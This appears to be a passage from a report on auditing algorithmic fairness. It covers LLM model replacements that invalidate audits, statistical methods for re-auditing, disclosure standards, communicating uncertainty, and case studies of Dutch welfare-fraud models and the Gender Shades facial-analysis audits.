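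A year after the first round, only one of the four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had shut down theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the service used for the audit. GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but the gap in average investment had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks later it was 0.38. A preference for French over white American names, originally 0.30 standard deviations, had disappeared.

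There is stronger evidence that GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences changed than that any single preference did. A joint test of nine effects, covering education, sex, origin and the university's country, showed a significant difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was significant on its own after adjustment for the small number of names and for multiple testing.

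The replacement models also favoured elite universities, by very different amounts.

| Provider | Elite gap, 2025 model | Elite gap, successor in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 (0.47 standard deviations) | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (0.42) | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (0.24) | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (0.23) | €19,691 (0.51) |

Mistral's gap shrank in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's investments varied much less. DeepSeek's preference shifted mainly from how much to invest to whom to fund. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The new one funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

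An audit result may change in as little as five weeks. The elite gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was about €37,000 in September 2026 and about €34,000 larger in October, although the name and version reported with each response were the same. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so the provider could have changed the model, or the variation between runs could have been unusually large.

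The preference for elite universities was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. When six models judged six different pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini concludes that the bias persists across the whole class of models, even though the evidence from any one model goes out of date. On this view, regulators should consider auditing a provider's successive models as a class.

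That conclusion is sound for elite education but riskier for race. GPT-4.1's preferences by origin changed within a year, and the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested did not share GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names. An auditor who found racial bias in one model could not assume that its successor had the same bias, or even one in the same direction.

The study has other limits. The 2025 responses do not record which model produced them, so Facchini identified GPT-4.1 from the code that sent the requests. He cannot say whether OpenAI altered how it served the model or substituted another. He tested three of the four successors a year after the models they replaced, so the results mix the effect of replacement with the passage of time. He developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds. ChatGPT generated the names, and he did not check how people perceive them. The task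 involved investment, so the changes may be larger or smaller in hiring.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the public policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. Before retiring a generally available model, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice, Anthropic promises 60 days, Together AI promises two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect, and Google promises none for stable versions. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for the model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

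These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, although large customers may have negotiated private terms. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions, but only Anthropic makes an unrestricted promise that the model itself will not change. That promise does not cover Anthropic's infrastructure, safety filters or default settings.

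An auditor could easily miss that a model has been replaced. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name kept working, and Google announced the switch in a changelog. An employer that had commissioned an audit of the older model could have kept citing the audit without knowing that the model had been replaced.

### When an auditor can vouch for the next version

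Repeat audits would be unnecessary if an auditor could approve updates in advance. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out when this is possible for the gap between two groups' selection rates. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The owner gives the auditor a random sample of the current model's decisions.
2. The owner declares the set of models to which it might switch.
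3. The auditor estimates the current gap.
4. The auditor searches the declared set for models with the same gap, within a margin ε.

The result stays true within the margin if the owner switches only to a model the auditor has identified in this way. An earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the audit sample. Ajarra and Basu object that this leaves the owner almost no freedom to change anything.

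Finding one acceptable replacement is easier than finding them all. If the set contains *N* models and the auditor accepts a probability δ of failure, the number of decisions that suffices to find one is roughly

(18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8*N* ÷ δ).

With a margin of five percentage points, a 5% risk of failure and 1,000 candidate models, an auditor would need about 86,000 decisions. With a million candidates, the auditor would need about 136,000. Estimating only the current model's gap to within five points would require about 1,500. The first two figures are upper bounds, so fewer may be enough in practice.

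Most kinds of model have adjustable numbers, so the set of possible replacements is infinite. A guarantee is then possible only if the set has a finite "SP dimension", a measure of how many different patterns of treatment between groups its models can produce. For example, rules that draw a straight line through two features can select or reject three people in all eight possible combinations. If two belong to one group and one to the other, Ajarra and Basu count only five patterns that differ in how they treat the groups.

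An audit can't guarantee that its result will hold for a replacement model if the set of possible replacements is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions on any number of people. A replacement could then agree with the current model on everyone in the audit sample and treat everyone else differently. Real neural networks have a limited number of parameters, so a guarantee is possible in principle, but it may require a sample too large to collect.

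The guarantee also fails if the owner chooses a model outside the declared set or the applicants change. A vendor that rents a language model usually cannot complete the second step, because it does not know what its provider will release next. The theory is more useful to a company that trains its own models. Ajarra and Basu tested it on COMPAS records and student data, replacing a simple statistical model with a random forest or a small neural network. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data.

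### Checking whether an update helped

When an auditor cannot approve an update in advance, it has to test the new version. Any claim by the company that the update reduced a disparity is worth checking. When Davis and colleagues recalibrated a second set of their hospital models whenever the predicted risks drifted from the actual rates, the gaps between groups narrowed in some cases and widened in others.

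Running both versions of a model on the same people is the fairest way to compare them, but it can still mislead. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) trace one problem to reporting the size of a gap without its direction. Suppose the old model selects 50% of each of two groups, and the new one selects 50% of the first and 55% of the second, so the gap has grown by five points. If the auditor tests 2,000 people from the first group and 500 from the second, chance alone will make the old model appear to have a gap of about two points on average. The new model's measured gap will average about five, so the auditor will report an average increase of only three points. Averaging ten such audits will not remove the error.

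An audit's conclusion also depends on how the margin of error is calculated. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits and analysed the same data with two standard methods. One gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. The other gave 376 correct conclusions but 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings that the disparity had fallen. Ceross and Zhu recommend choosing a method suited to the comparison, stating how large a change must be to count, and publishing each group's rates. The separate rates show whether a gap narrowed only because the new model treats the better-off group worse.

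### What each remedy costs and who must act

Four remedies are available, and they catch different changes.

| Remedy | What it can miss | Main cost | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual audit | Anything that changes between audits | One full audit a year | Employer or vendor |
| Re-audit after each change | Unannounced changes and gradual shifts in applicants | One full audit per change | Provider gives notice; employer or vendor arranges the audit |
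| Continuous monitoring | Whether a detected change affects fairness, or small disparities when applicants are few | From under a dollar to a few dollars a year to detect changes in a model; more to track outcomes | Employer, vendor, regulator or outside researchers |
| Version record with every response | Changes to serving that the record does not cover | Small for each response, plus storage | Provider supplies it; employer or vendor keeps it |

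An annual audit is easy to schedule and enforce, and New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for a year. But a provider can replace a model the day after the audit, and all the notice periods Facchini found are shorter than a year.

Re-audits triggered by changes might not cost much more on average. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 language-model services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. In the team's later study, 8 of 53 services changed within 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per service per year. Rates varied widely between companies. The first study found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, but its test ignored small shifts. Its monitoring also covered at most part of the year between Facchini's first two audits.

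Providers seldom explain such changes. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. Public weights therefore offer little protection when another company runs the model, but an employer that runs the model on its own computers decides when to update it.

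Detecting a change to a model is cheap. The first method sends the single letter "x" every hour and checks whether the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply have shifted. At GPT-4.1's prices this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods, but only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach provide these probabilities. The later method needs only the reply. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start with either of two words, so even a tiny change to the model affects which word it tends to choose. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 a year at the same prices. A provider could evade either test by recognising the monitoring requests and answering them with the old model.

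These detectors show that something has changed, but not whether the new version treats women worse. To find out, an employer could track selection rates with a test that allows repeated checks, such as the betting method. But if 40 men and 40 women apply each month, it would take about ten months to collect the 390 of each that a standard test needs to detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. Tests on invented applicants are faster, and the auditor can run them as soon as a detector raises an alarm.

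With a version record, the employer would know which model made each decision and which audit applies to it. Facchini wants every response to include the names of the requested model and the one that answered, along with a technical fingerprint. The fingerprint would have to cover filters and settings as well as the model, since Claude's results changed while the reported version stayed the same.

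The cheapest reliable arrangement is probably to re-audit when version records or change detectors show that the model has changed, and to keep an annual audit for changes in the applicants. If the provider gives notice, the employer can test the replacement before switching to it. The employer or vendor pays for the audits, but the provider decides how many are necessary by choosing when to change the model. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, but on Facchini's reading it sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model. Until a law sets one, vendors will have to negotiate notice and stability in their contracts, and small vendors have little bargaining power with the companies that supply their models.

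## Reporting findings to policymakers and the public

An audit result can go out of date within weeks, so readers need to know which version of the system the auditor tested and when. They also need several other facts to judge a finding, and auditors often omit most of them.

### What a report has to state

Suppose a consultancy has audited the screening tool from the earlier example, which recommended 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The table uses invented details to show what the consultancy's report should disclose.

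| Item | Example | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor and payer | A consultancy that the vendor chose and paid; the vendor could comment on the report but not veto it | How much influence the vendor had |
| System | Version 4.2, with a cut-off of 70 points | Whether the employer still uses what the auditor tested |
| Data | The vendor's records of applicants for sales jobs at one employer, January to June 2026 | Whether the result applies to other jobs or employers |
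| Group sizes | 100 men and 100 women | How much chance could affect the result |
| Missing data | Another 30 applicants did not state their sex; the tool recommended 12 of them | Whether the missing people could change the result |
| Measure | Impact ratio, which the auditor chose before seeing the data | Whether the auditor could have picked the most flattering measure |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.09 | Which conclusions the data rule out |
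| Limits | No data on race or job performance | Which questions remain open |
| Vendor's response | The vendor accepts the figures and will supply another year of records | Whether anyone disputes the facts |

The missing applicants matter here almost as much as chance does. If the 12 the tool recommended were all men and the 18 it rejected were all women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates would be 0.61. If the 12 were all women and the 18 were all men, it would be 1.10.

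Ragnedda and Ruiu also want auditors to check whether people can challenge a decision, reach a responsible official and get an error corrected in time.

### Audit washing and audit cards

Leaving these facts out makes audit washing easy, because readers may assume that an audit as narrow as HireVue's covered the whole product. Goodman and Trehu raised the problem in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), as legislatures were starting to adopt mandatory audits. *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that fairness audits now mainly legitimise the systems they examine and risk creating "a false sense of resolution". *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) is more hopeful and proposes governing AI audits through standards bodies like those in aviation and nuclear energy.

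A simpler remedy is a standard checklist, like the one *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes, which auditors could publish separately or as part of a longer report. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One useful item is "obsolescence criteria", the changes to a system or its use after which readers should stop relying on the result.

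Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models for how much they disclosed, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, pay and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on selection, pay and conflicts of interest, and it was mostly about the people whose performance was compared with the AI's. No report gave criteria for when it would become obsolete. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws and policies, only eight required or recommended disclosing how auditors were selected and paid, and only two did so for access and resources.

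Many of these reports came from developers evaluating their own models, so third-party fairness audits may disclose more. The scores also measure disclosure rather than quality, so an auditor who says that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks. Readers still have to trust that an audit card is accurate. Without a public register of all audits, a company could also publish only its most favourable card.

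### Rewriting "impact ratio 0.8, passed"

A vendor could summarise the audit in the table as "impact ratio 0.8, passed". Every word of that is misleading or incomplete. A sound statement for a journalist might read:

> Among sales applicants at one employer who stated their sex, the tool recommended 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A gap that large would occur about one time in six even if the tool favoured neither sex. The audit therefore shows neither that the tool disadvantages women nor that it is fair. The vendor paid for the audit and supplied the records, which cover January to June 2026.

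A legislator needs to know what the result means for a rule:

> This audit is too small to settle whether the tool meets the four-fifths guideline. The measured ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8, but the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.59, a serious disadvantage for women, or as high as 1.09, a slight advantage. With about 390 applicants of each sex, an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. A law that treats this result as a pass would reward vendors for supplying few records. The law should require more data when a result is inconclusive and should say whether a ratio of exactly 0.8 passes.

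The version for journalists uses counts of people because readers can picture them and newspapers can print them without explanation. The version for legislators gives the interval and the sample size because a statute could set requirements for both.

### One number or several

An auditor with several reliable figures still has to choose which to report first. Amsterdam built a model to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, and gave the model's results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives rates for the first version of the model, and the last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

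| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 | 18.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 | 4.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 | 18.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 | −6.3 |

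A journalist could truthfully report that the model was 70% more likely to flag innocent non-Dutch applicants than innocent Dutch ones, that it wrongly flagged four more in every hundred of them, or that its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city judged its model by the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, but the measure showed the smallest gap of the three that showed a gap against non-Dutch applicants. Publishing the results for all four measures lets readers see that the conclusion depends on the measure, as it did with COMPAS.

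The same difference between groups can look small or large depending on which ratio an auditor reports. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 96% of women, the impact ratio is 0.98, which looks nearly equal, but the tool rejects women twice as often as men. Both ratios describe a difference of two people in every hundred. An auditor should therefore report both groups' rates alongside any ratio and, if possible, the number of people affected.

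### Naming companies and telling stories

Naming a company lets its customers and employees respond to a finding, but it also exposes the company to harm if the finding is wrong. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) faced this tradeoff in *A Discrimination Report Card*, which graded 97 large US employers on racial discrimination. They used the experiment mentioned earlier, which sent up to 1,000 fictitious applications to each of 108 companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 7% less often overall, but the estimates for individual companies were too noisy to rank them reliably.

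Kline and colleagues therefore gave companies the same grade unless they had good evidence that one discriminated more than another. They treated a wrong ordering as four times as costly as a right one was valuable. If *p* is the probability that company A discriminates more than company B, ranking A as worse is worthwhile only if

*p* − 4 × (1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must exceed 0.8. Applying this to every pair, and taking account of each company's industry, produced just four grades. They put an expected 5.2% of pairs in the wrong order and captured 47% of the variation between companies. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very little bias.

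The 2023 version of "A Discrimination Report Card" withheld the companies' names pending peer review, and the 2024 version disclosed them. Kline and colleagues argued that job seekers cannot avoid biased employers they cannot identify, and that executives have little reason to improve if they cannot compare their company with others. Broad grades with published margins of error are a good compromise because they let auditors name companies without implying that the one ranked 40th is worse than the one ranked 41st.

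Individual stories can also help readers understand a finding. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances. Its subject was the environment, so the effect may differ for audits. A story about one rejected applicant cannot show that a tool is unfair, because even a fair tool rejects people. The auditor should say how common such cases are and whether the statistics support the explanation the story suggests.

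### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out margins of error for fear that readers will stop believing the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a vague caveat that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming. All then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

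*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports the same comparison, made early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. They saw this number alone, with a range from 10% to 34%, or with a vague caveat. A second study asked 2,309 people in the UK about numbers of deaths. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with showing the number alone.

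| Study | Trust in number: range | Trust in number: vague caveat | Trust in source: range | Trust in source: vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | Not significant | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | Not significant | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | Not significant | −0.25 | Not significant | Not significant |

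van der Bles and colleagues also ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a short survey. Some had read that the rate was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven were free of major methodological problems, but these gave the same result. Disagreement between experts seems to do more harm than a margin of error. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*,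 found that expert disagreement lowered credibility by 0.12 standard deviations, whereas admitting gaps in knowledge raised it by 0.09.

Readers' existing beliefs may also affect how they react to uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected uncertainty to reduce trust most among people who already believed what the evidence showed. If so, an auditor who reports a margin of error would lose the most trust among readers who already suspected the company. But van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

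Most of this evidence concerns official statistics or science rather than accusations against a company, and it measures trust, not whether readers understood the range or acted on it. The ranges were also easier to accept than many in audits. An unemployment rate of 3.7% means much the same as one of 4.1%, whereas an impact ratio between 0.59 and 1.09 could mean serious discrimination or none. Still, the results give auditors little reason to hide a margin of error and good reason to print the actual range instead of a sentence advising caution.

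### Advance notice to the auditee

Auditors have good reason to settle factual disputes before publication if public disagreement damages a finding more than a stated margin of error does. Many do this by showing the audited company their results in advance, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with Gender Shades. The company may point out that the auditor tested a discontinued version, misread a column or included confidential data about individuals. It may also fix a fault before others can exploit it. Researchers who looked for hiring audits on New York employers' websites sent the employers their findings and asked for corrections, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

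Advance notice also gives the company time to resist. It can threaten to sue, keep asking for more time or announce its own favourable audit first. It can also change the system and dismiss the findings as out of date, which would be accurate but would not address the old version's effects on people. The two university agreements with pymetrics limited these risks by setting deadlines and giving the company no veto.

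A good notice procedure would have one fixed deadline. The auditor would save the system's outputs before contacting the company, correct factual errors but not negotiate conclusions, and publish the company's reply. The auditor would also list any changes made after the company commented, so readers could see whether they only corrected errors or also softened the findings.

### Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam

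An investigation of a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam shows how these choices work in practice. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used machine learning to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, but investigators went into the homes of others and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

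Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for material on such systems. Only Rotterdam released nearly everything. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city supplied the source code, a list of the model's 315 inputs, its own performance evaluations and, eventually, the model itself. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data, but it accidentally included them in the code of a web page of charts. The records contained no names or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to use the data and delete them after publication.

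The reporters first compared different groups' scores in the training data. They then changed one characteristic at a time and rescored everyone to see whether that characteristic itself made a difference. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the riskiest tenth as in the training data overall. When the reporters changed only parenthood, the figure for parents of one child fell to 1.09, so most of the disparity came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Scoring everyone as having poor rather than good Dutch made them 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

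Braun and colleagues published their method, code, results for every input and the names of ten outside reviewers. They also explained that they could not compare error rates because the city had withheld the records of who had actually broken the rules, and that their data were unrepresentative. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, and only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

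Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It agreed that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and said it had changed the model's inputs four times without removing the bias. It asked the reporters to delete the training data and declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing.

The investigation's effect is harder to establish. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the investigation. But Braun and colleagues report that the city had already suspended it in 2021, and an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website says the suspension followed criticism from government-backed auditors. The reporters may have made it harder for the city to bring the model back, but they did not stop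 it from being used in the first place.

Amsterdam gave the reporters less data but let them shape the analysis. Because of privacy law, the city ran their tests itself and returned only totals for each group. The reporters had to trust these figures, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. After finding that its first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, Amsterdam adjusted the training data and tried the model on real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the project that November, and the deciding factor seems to have been its own trial rather than publicity.

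### Simple messages and exact ones

The Rotterdam findings also show how shortening a result can make it inaccurate. One of the outside reviewers called the model "essentially random guessing", but the city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, about 32% of those the model selected would have done so. It would have been more accurate, and almost as striking, to say that about two-thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

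The most dramatic statistic, that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man, needs similar care. The reporters built these profiles partly from characteristics they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the figure describes an extreme contrast, not the typical gap between migrants and other residents. The methodology explains this, but someone who reads only the headline would not know it.

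Other writers may drop the remaining qualifications. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote that the algorithm discriminated by ethnicity. The reporters had no data on ethnicity and had tested the effect of language instead. Feathers's wording is defensible, because the Dutch human rights institute regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin, but critics can object that nobody measured ethnicity.

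Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time or technical training and often read evaluations only at a high level. Auditors should therefore write a short summary themselves, rather than publish only a technical report. The summary should leave out details that only make a finding more precise, but keep any that could reverse it. In Rotterdam, an auditor could have written: "The model flagged people with poor Dutch about twice as often, and the city has not released the records that would show whether that was justified." A journalist could quote this, and the city could not refute it by publishing a number the auditor had left out.

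## What happened after Gender Shades named the companies

Gender Shades offers better evidence than the Rotterdam case on whether publicity changes a system. Researchers tested the same facial-analysis products before and after the study named their makers, and in the second round they also tested products from two companies it had not named.

### A benchmark of parliamentarians

According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the study began with an art installation for which Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, was using commercial face-tracking software that did not work reliably for darker-skinned people. She then tried photographs of herself in several other programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

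Existing test photo collections could not show how common such failures were. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. A product could fail on all of them and still be accurate about 95% of the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built a benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women and freely usable photographs on their websites, and the six countries covered both ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25%, lighter-skinned women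 23% and lighter-skinned men 30%.

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Each product had to label a face as male or female. The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong.

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
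| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the products misidentified gender 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, close to the 50% error rate expected from guessing.

Photo quality was one possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin ranged from very light to very dark, and they found the same pattern. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Skin colour may still not be the whole cause, because it goes together with face shapes and hairstyles that may have been rare in the companies' training data.

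### Notice, then names

The researchers told the companies first, in a procedure that resembles the way security specialists report software flaws:

1. On December 19, 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies with the names removed, and told them when it would become public.
2. On February 9, 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results, and the published paper named the products.
3. On February 24 the researchers presented the paper at an academic conference. At the time of publication Buolamwini also released IBM's results for an updated version of its product.

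Gender Shades deliberately named several competitors at once. If one company fixed its product, the others would look worse by comparison. This put pressure on all of them that they would not have faced if the paper had left out their names.

The auditors were mostly independent of the companies they tested. No company commissioned the study, and the researchers used only the access that any customer had. But Gebru, a graduate student at Stanford during the work, had joined Microsoft's research division by the time of publication, and Microsoft's product did best in the test. Nothing suggests that her job affected the result, and anyone with the portraits could have repeated the test. An auditor today would be expected to disclose such a connection, and the paper did so by printing her affiliation.

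### The second test

On August 21, 2018, the researchers ran the same portraits through the three products again, and through two others: Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small American firm that had responded publicly to the first study. Rekognition interested them because Amazon was promoting it to police forces. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) reported the results the following January. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

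| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

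All three named companies released new versions after receiving the paper: IBM in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. Errors on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error fell too, so the improvement did not come from making the products less accurate for other groups. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

### Did naming cause the improvement?

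IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 in 2018, on the same photographs, a drop too large to be due to chance. It is harder to say whether the audit caused the drop, because facial analysis was improving quickly and the companies might have released better versions anyway.

Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough comparison group. If the whole industry had been solving the problem, their products should also have been good by August 2018, but they were about as poor as the named products had been a year earlier. However, nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse position. That is hard to believe for Amazon. To match even the smallest drop in error rate among the named companies, its product would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% on darker-skinned women, no better than guessing. Kairos would have had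 to start at about 40%, not much worse than IBM's starting rate.

The researchers also did not choose the two companies at random. Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and had less money to spend on new data. It knew about Gender Shades, because its chief executive had written about it. So if the audit did make the difference, knowing about the problem was apparently not enough on its own, at least for a company of that size.

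In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that IBM had been working on its new model for roughly eight to nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to [Buolamwini's] paper". On that timeline, the work began around May or June 2017, half a year before the paper reached IBM, so the audit cannot have been the reason IBM started. But the audit may well have affected what IBM checked and when it released the model. Puri also said that IBM had addressed Buolamwini's questions directly and had used her benchmark, and IBM released the model one day before the conference presentation.

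The connection to the audit is clearer at Microsoft, which linked to Gender Shades and said its June 2018 update addressed "recent concerns" about lighter and darker skin. Its engineers had expanded the training and test data, collected new photographs with skin tone, sex and age in mind, improved the classifier, and consulted the company's fairness specialists. Megvii's Face++ improved the most, but Megvii said the least about its changes. The researchers looked only at English-language sources, so the company may have explained them in Chinese.

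A later test adds some support. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products in October 2019, nine months after the second study had named Amazon. By then, Amazon's and Microsoft's products were each nearly equal across groups at labelling gender. Clarifai, which no earlier audit in the series had covered, had a 19-point gap. So the industry as a whole had not solved the problem, and the products with small gaps belonged to companies that an audit had named. However, Amazon says it had made large improvements in November 2018, two months before the second study's results came out.

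Naming the companies probably led them to make fixes sooner and to focus those fixes on darker-skinned women, but the evidence does not show how large the effect was. Buolamwini is an author of both studies, so she was assessing the effect of her own work. An independent team could have produced stronger evidence by secretly testing ten products, naming five at random and retesting all ten a year later. However, it would have had to withhold its findings about the other five from the people affected.

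### Better at the test or better in general

Developers can tune a product to a known benchmark, but Buolamwini and Raji say that they had not shared the portraits with the public or any company before the second test. The first page of *Gender Shades* nevertheless offers the benchmark for download. Even without the download, a company could rebuild the benchmark from the paper's description of the parliaments and the method, as IBM did. Buolamwini and Raji acknowledge that the new versions of the products may have fitted these faces too closely.

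The October 2019 test suggests that the improvements were also limited to the task the audits had measured, labelling gender. Microsoft's and Amazon's products now did this almost equally well across groups, but when they estimated age, which the audits had not measured, there were gaps of 29 points. If the companies had removed the underlying cause, for instance by training on a more varied set of faces for every task, the age gaps should have shrunk too.

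Matching faces, the task that matters most to the police, is different from classifying gender. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested 189 algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, wrong matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and African American women often fared worst. The results show that a good score on gender was not enough to infer fair matching. Because NIST tested most of the industry, they do not show whether the three named companies had improved at matching.

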